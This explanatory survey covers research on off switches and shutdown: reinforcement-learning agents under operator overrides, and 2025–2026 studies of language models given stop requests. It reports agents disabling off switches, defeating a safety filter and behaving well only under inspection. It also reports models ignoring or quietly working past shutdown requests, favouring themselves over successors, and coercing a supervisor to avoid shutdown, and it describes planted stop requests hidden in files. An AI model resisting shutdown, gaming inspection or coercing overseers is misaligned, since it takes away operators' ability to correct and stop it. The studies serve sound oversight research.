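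In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the agent's action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and determines how likely each next state is. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one more ingredient,

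> P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody intervenes, this equals π(a | s). If an operator always holds the robot still in state s, it is 1 for standing still, whatever the robot chose. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act. Worn motors and physical damage fit the same description, since they too make the agent do something it did not choose.

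An agent that loses reward through overrides might avoid them in two ways. It might move to states where they are rarer, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling its off switch. Or it might adopt a policy that triggers fewer overrides, such as one that looks harmless under inspection. Whether the agent learns to do either depends on the training algorithm.

The simplest algorithms, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep those with the highest reward. An override that lowers the reward counts against the policy that led to it, so the search favours policies that avoid such overrides, however they do so.

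Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it carries out action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After a step that leads to state s′, it adjusts this estimate towards

> R(s, a) + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′).

Overrides do not distort this calculation. First, the algorithm updates its estimate for the action the agent carried out. When the operator holds the agent still, the agent learns what standing still leads to, and its estimate for the action it had chosen stays the same. Second, the maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action in s′, even if the operator nearly always stops it there. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values for a world without overrides, as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state.

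Another algorithm, *Sarsa*, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of one next action. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent carries out next, even if an override imposed it. It therefore learns to avoid states where overrides will reduce its reward. But it ignores an override at the current step, so it has no incentive to disguise its policy. *Virtual Sarsa* samples the next action from the agent's own policy and ends up ignoring overrides, as Q-learning does.

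### Tests in small simulated worlds

Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms on a task with imperfect oversight. The agent first chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which earns −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, and each algorithm produced the same policy every time. The last column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

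| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. An agent that always completed the task properly would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning did far worse, but Langlois and Everitt consider its policy arguably preferable because the supervisor can immediately see that something is wrong with the reward. They also mention a 2018 case in which William Saunders and colleagues used a learned filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to defeat the filter.

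Jan Leike and colleagues included two further tests in a set of gridworlds they published in 2017. In the off-switch test, the agent has to pass a cell where a supervisor stops it half the time, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. In the whisky test, a bottle lies on the shortest path to the goal. Drinking from it earns a small reward, but after that a random action, usually an unhelpful one, replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time.

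| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

None of the four algorithms passed both tests. The ones that left the switch alone also accepted damage to themselves from the whisky, because the model represents the supervisor and the whisky in the same way. Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning does not, yet the two behave alike. This rules out the explanation Leike and colleagues had suspected, that the algorithms behave differently because only some of them learn about their current policy.

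A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by describing the two events differently. Once the agent has drunk the whisky, the designer can record the action it chose instead of the random one it carried out. The random movement then counts as a *state transition*, part of how the world responds to the agent's choices, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If the supervisor's intervention remains an *action modification*, Q-learning still ignores it. The designer has this choice only when the change to the action depends solely on the state and what the agent would do there, which rules out a supervisor who first tests the agent in a simulation.

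The same choice arises for the four-state machine. The table of its states treats a press as a state transition, because a press moves the machine from R to Off whichever action it takes. With 100 steps of work and a 1% chance of a press at each step, a Q-learner with negligible discounting would therefore give up as much as 37 units to disconnect the switch, like the earlier reward-maximising machine. The designer could instead represent the same presses, occurring equally often, as a forced action, "stand still", repeated until the work period ends. The machine would then value work at the full 100 units and would gain nothing by disconnecting the switch.

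Like an agent with utility indifference, however, an agent that ignores overrides has no reason to protect the switch either.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Langlois and Everitt generalised an earlier result from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). That paper describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its task learns to stay indoors, even though its operator wanted the boxes brought in.

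An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. More precisely, if all interruptions stop at some moment, the value of the agent's policy from then on must approach the value of the best possible policy as learning continues.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions do not bias the policy Q-learning converges to, but can bias ordinary Sarsa's. In their counterexample, each reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one place, or 1 per step by moving to a second place, where the operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where the operator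 cannot interrupt it. Virtual Sarsa removes this bias by sampling the next action in its update from the agent's own policy.

The result for Q-learning comes with an awkward condition. An agent that people always stop at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it, so the proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes during learning. In one permitted schedule, a press takes effect at step t with probability

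> 1 − c/log t,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still do nothing after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. This is a poor property for an emergency stop. A designer can avoid the problem by finishing the training first and fitting a reliable button afterwards, but that does not help with a machine that keeps learning while it works.

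Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This answers the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe in the same way. Langlois and Everitt ran one such method, REINFORCE, in an additional experiment and found that it behaved unlike any of their other algorithms, but did not work out why. This gap matters because developers train language models largely with relatives of REINFORCE.

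### Training against an adversary that takes over

Q-learning leaves overrides out of its estimates. *Action-robust training* does the opposite and teaches the agent to expect the worst from them. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an agent with policy π and an adversary with policy π̄. At each step, the adversary takes control with probability α, so the chance that the agent carries out action a in state s is

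> (1 − α)π(a | s) + απ̄(a | s).

The training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward against the most damaging adversary. If α is 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. As α rises, the agent has to prepare for more frequent interference. Tessler and colleagues meant this version to represent sudden pushes. In a second version, which represents a steady interfering force, the agent carries out a blend of its own action and the adversary's, (1 − α)a + αā, at every step. In tests on simulated robots, their training produced policies that coped with abrupt disturbances and changes in the robot's mass. It also improved performance when nothing interfered.

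An agent trained against an adversary that can override its actions is the closest trained counterpart of an agent that treats its operator as a disturbance. The adversary always picks the action that reduces the agent's reward most, whereas real operators usually intervene to prevent harm. The agent maximises its average reward, so it weighs an override by its probability, unlike an agent with a worst-case guarantee.

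Suppose the four-state machine can power itself down in R, but not after it has permanently disconnected its switch. If α is 1%, the adversary will power the machine down on about 1% of its steps in R. This gives the machine roughly the same incentive to disconnect the switch as an operator who presses it that often. The designer may have chosen α with pushes in mind, but the machine would still guard against being switched off on 1% of its steps, even if its real operator almost never pressed the switch.

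It is unclear whether anyone has trained an agent in this way and then checked whether it avoids a human's overrides. The off-switch gridworld would be a natural test. Later work has taken other directions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary to adding a small perturbation δ to each action, with no component larger than ε. They calculate the worst perturbation from the agent's own value estimates instead of training a second agent to find it. Such small perturbations seldom amount to a stop, so an agent trained against them may have learned little about being halted.

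An operator can also restrict an agent by removing options before it chooses. In Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, an adversary learns which legal moves to remove from a player in poker and other games. In the largest poker game, the player lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves disappeared at random, and 3.00 against the adversary. Continued training under the same restrictions did not restore a player's performance. The players had no move that could restore their lost options, so the experiment measured how much the restrictions harmed them, but not whether they would have resisted.

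### Language models that receive a request to stop

An override takes effect whatever the agent chose, but a request to stop reaches a language model as text and works only if the model acts on it. Researchers therefore can't predict much about how a language model will respond from the proofs about Q-learning, and have to test it.

David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

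These rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Clarifying that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

In 2025, after Schlatter and colleagues released early results, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran follow-up experiments. They gave three leading models firmer instructions that also explained how to comply, which was to ask for the next problem as usual, and all resistance disappeared. It did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, the request to stop came only after the models had handed in their answers,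 and the models always complied.

Thorstad draws modest conclusions from Schlatter and colleagues' study because it used a single task in which nobody could come to serious harm, and because most of the resistance that persisted after a clear instruction came from one model. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the study as evidence of a coming catastrophe. But an operator in an emergency may not have written the ideal instruction beforehand, and a 72% failure rate after a plain request to comply is a serious fault in a working product.

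### A request that the model can check

A model may also have a good reason to ignore a request to stop, because an intruder could have written it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the request carries the trusted operator's signature. They cut off recordings of coding agents at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded the next response. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on working.

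The experiment covered seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard benchmarks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of real developers working with AI. With six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption per task, there were 63,000 tests in total. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

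Biyani and colleagues also ran earlier versions without the signature check. In one, the request arrived as plain text. In another, they hid a request to stop inside a file or query result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore a hidden request, because anyone who can edit the data could have planted it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on hidden requests |
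|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who was asking, models tended either to ignore genuine requests or to obey illegitimate ones. Qwen ignored every hidden request but also nearly half of the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed almost everyone. Fable 5 disobeyed almost a quarter of the plain requests, but none once it could verify them. The check can therefore make an agent harder for an intruder to stop without making it harder for its operator to do so.

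In 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, the model confirmed the signature and still did not stop. These cases make up less than 1% of all responses in each setting. Some of them look like confusion, since in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing.

When the models did not comply on the benchmarks, they usually issued another command for their task without openly refusing the request, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed most of the non-compliance.

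These tests leave out some important behaviour. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the model's next response and blocked its commands, so they did not observe whether it would have stopped for good. The models also had no chance to prevent a request from being sent. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score, as would one that had disabled its off switch in advance.

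Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. For the benchmarks, the average estimate was above 0.9 even before the request to stop. For SWE-chat, it rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the request appeared, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. This suggests that tests built from developers' conversations are harder to recognise, although the tested models' own estimates might differ from the judges'.

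### Choosing between oneself and a successor

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for self-preservation in the advice that models give. Each scenario describes a current AI system and a candidate to replace it, and the benchmark scores favour the candidate on average. Each model decided twice whether to replace the current system, once in the role of that system and once in the role of the candidate. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model chose to keep the current system when playing that system, but chose to replace it when playing the candidate.

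Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models playing the old system often mentioned switching costs that were not in the scenario, but dismissed such costs when playing the candidate. Letting a model reason for longer usually lowered its rate. Qwen3-8B's rate was 86% without extended reasoning and 42% with it.

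This measure shows less than its name suggests, because a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score high even if it had no interest in its own survival. The rate also fell as the candidate's advantage grew. This fits a model that argues its assigned side until the case becomes too weak, but not one that must survive at any cost, which would have no reason to care how good its successor was.

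### Survival, unfinished work or unclear instructions

Grok 4's resistance to shutdown fell from at least 88% to 2% as its instructions became firmer, and the models in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests always stopped once they had finished their work. An agent bound by a survival constraint would resist shutdown regardless of how its instructions were worded or whether it had work left.

The models' tendency to finish a task explains more of the results. In each setting, 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues analysed put the task ahead of the request, and others said that the work was nearly done. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. When the request warned that the model had nearly used up its text budget, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. Non-compliance was lowest in all three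 settings when the request said the task had been cancelled, which left the model with nothing to finish.

Unclear instructions account for many of the remaining failures to stop. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check. But unclear instructions cannot explain why a model would verify a request, understand it and then ask for more time.

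This evidence about motives is limited because a separate model assigned the reasons, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave none. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which trains a small model's responses towards accepting shutdown, also warns that choosing to keep running does not show a self-preservation motive.

A model that resists only to finish its work can still be dangerous. Thornley's theorem and Clark's argument about overrides both predict resistance from agents that care only about their task. This kind of resistance differs in practice because a developer who anticipates it can reduce it by changing the task or putting the stop command first.

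Unfinished work cannot be the whole explanation, because some models resisted shutdown when they had no assigned task. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 and other models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut them down. Claude 4 tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. Most of the models did the same even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. The researchers suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario.
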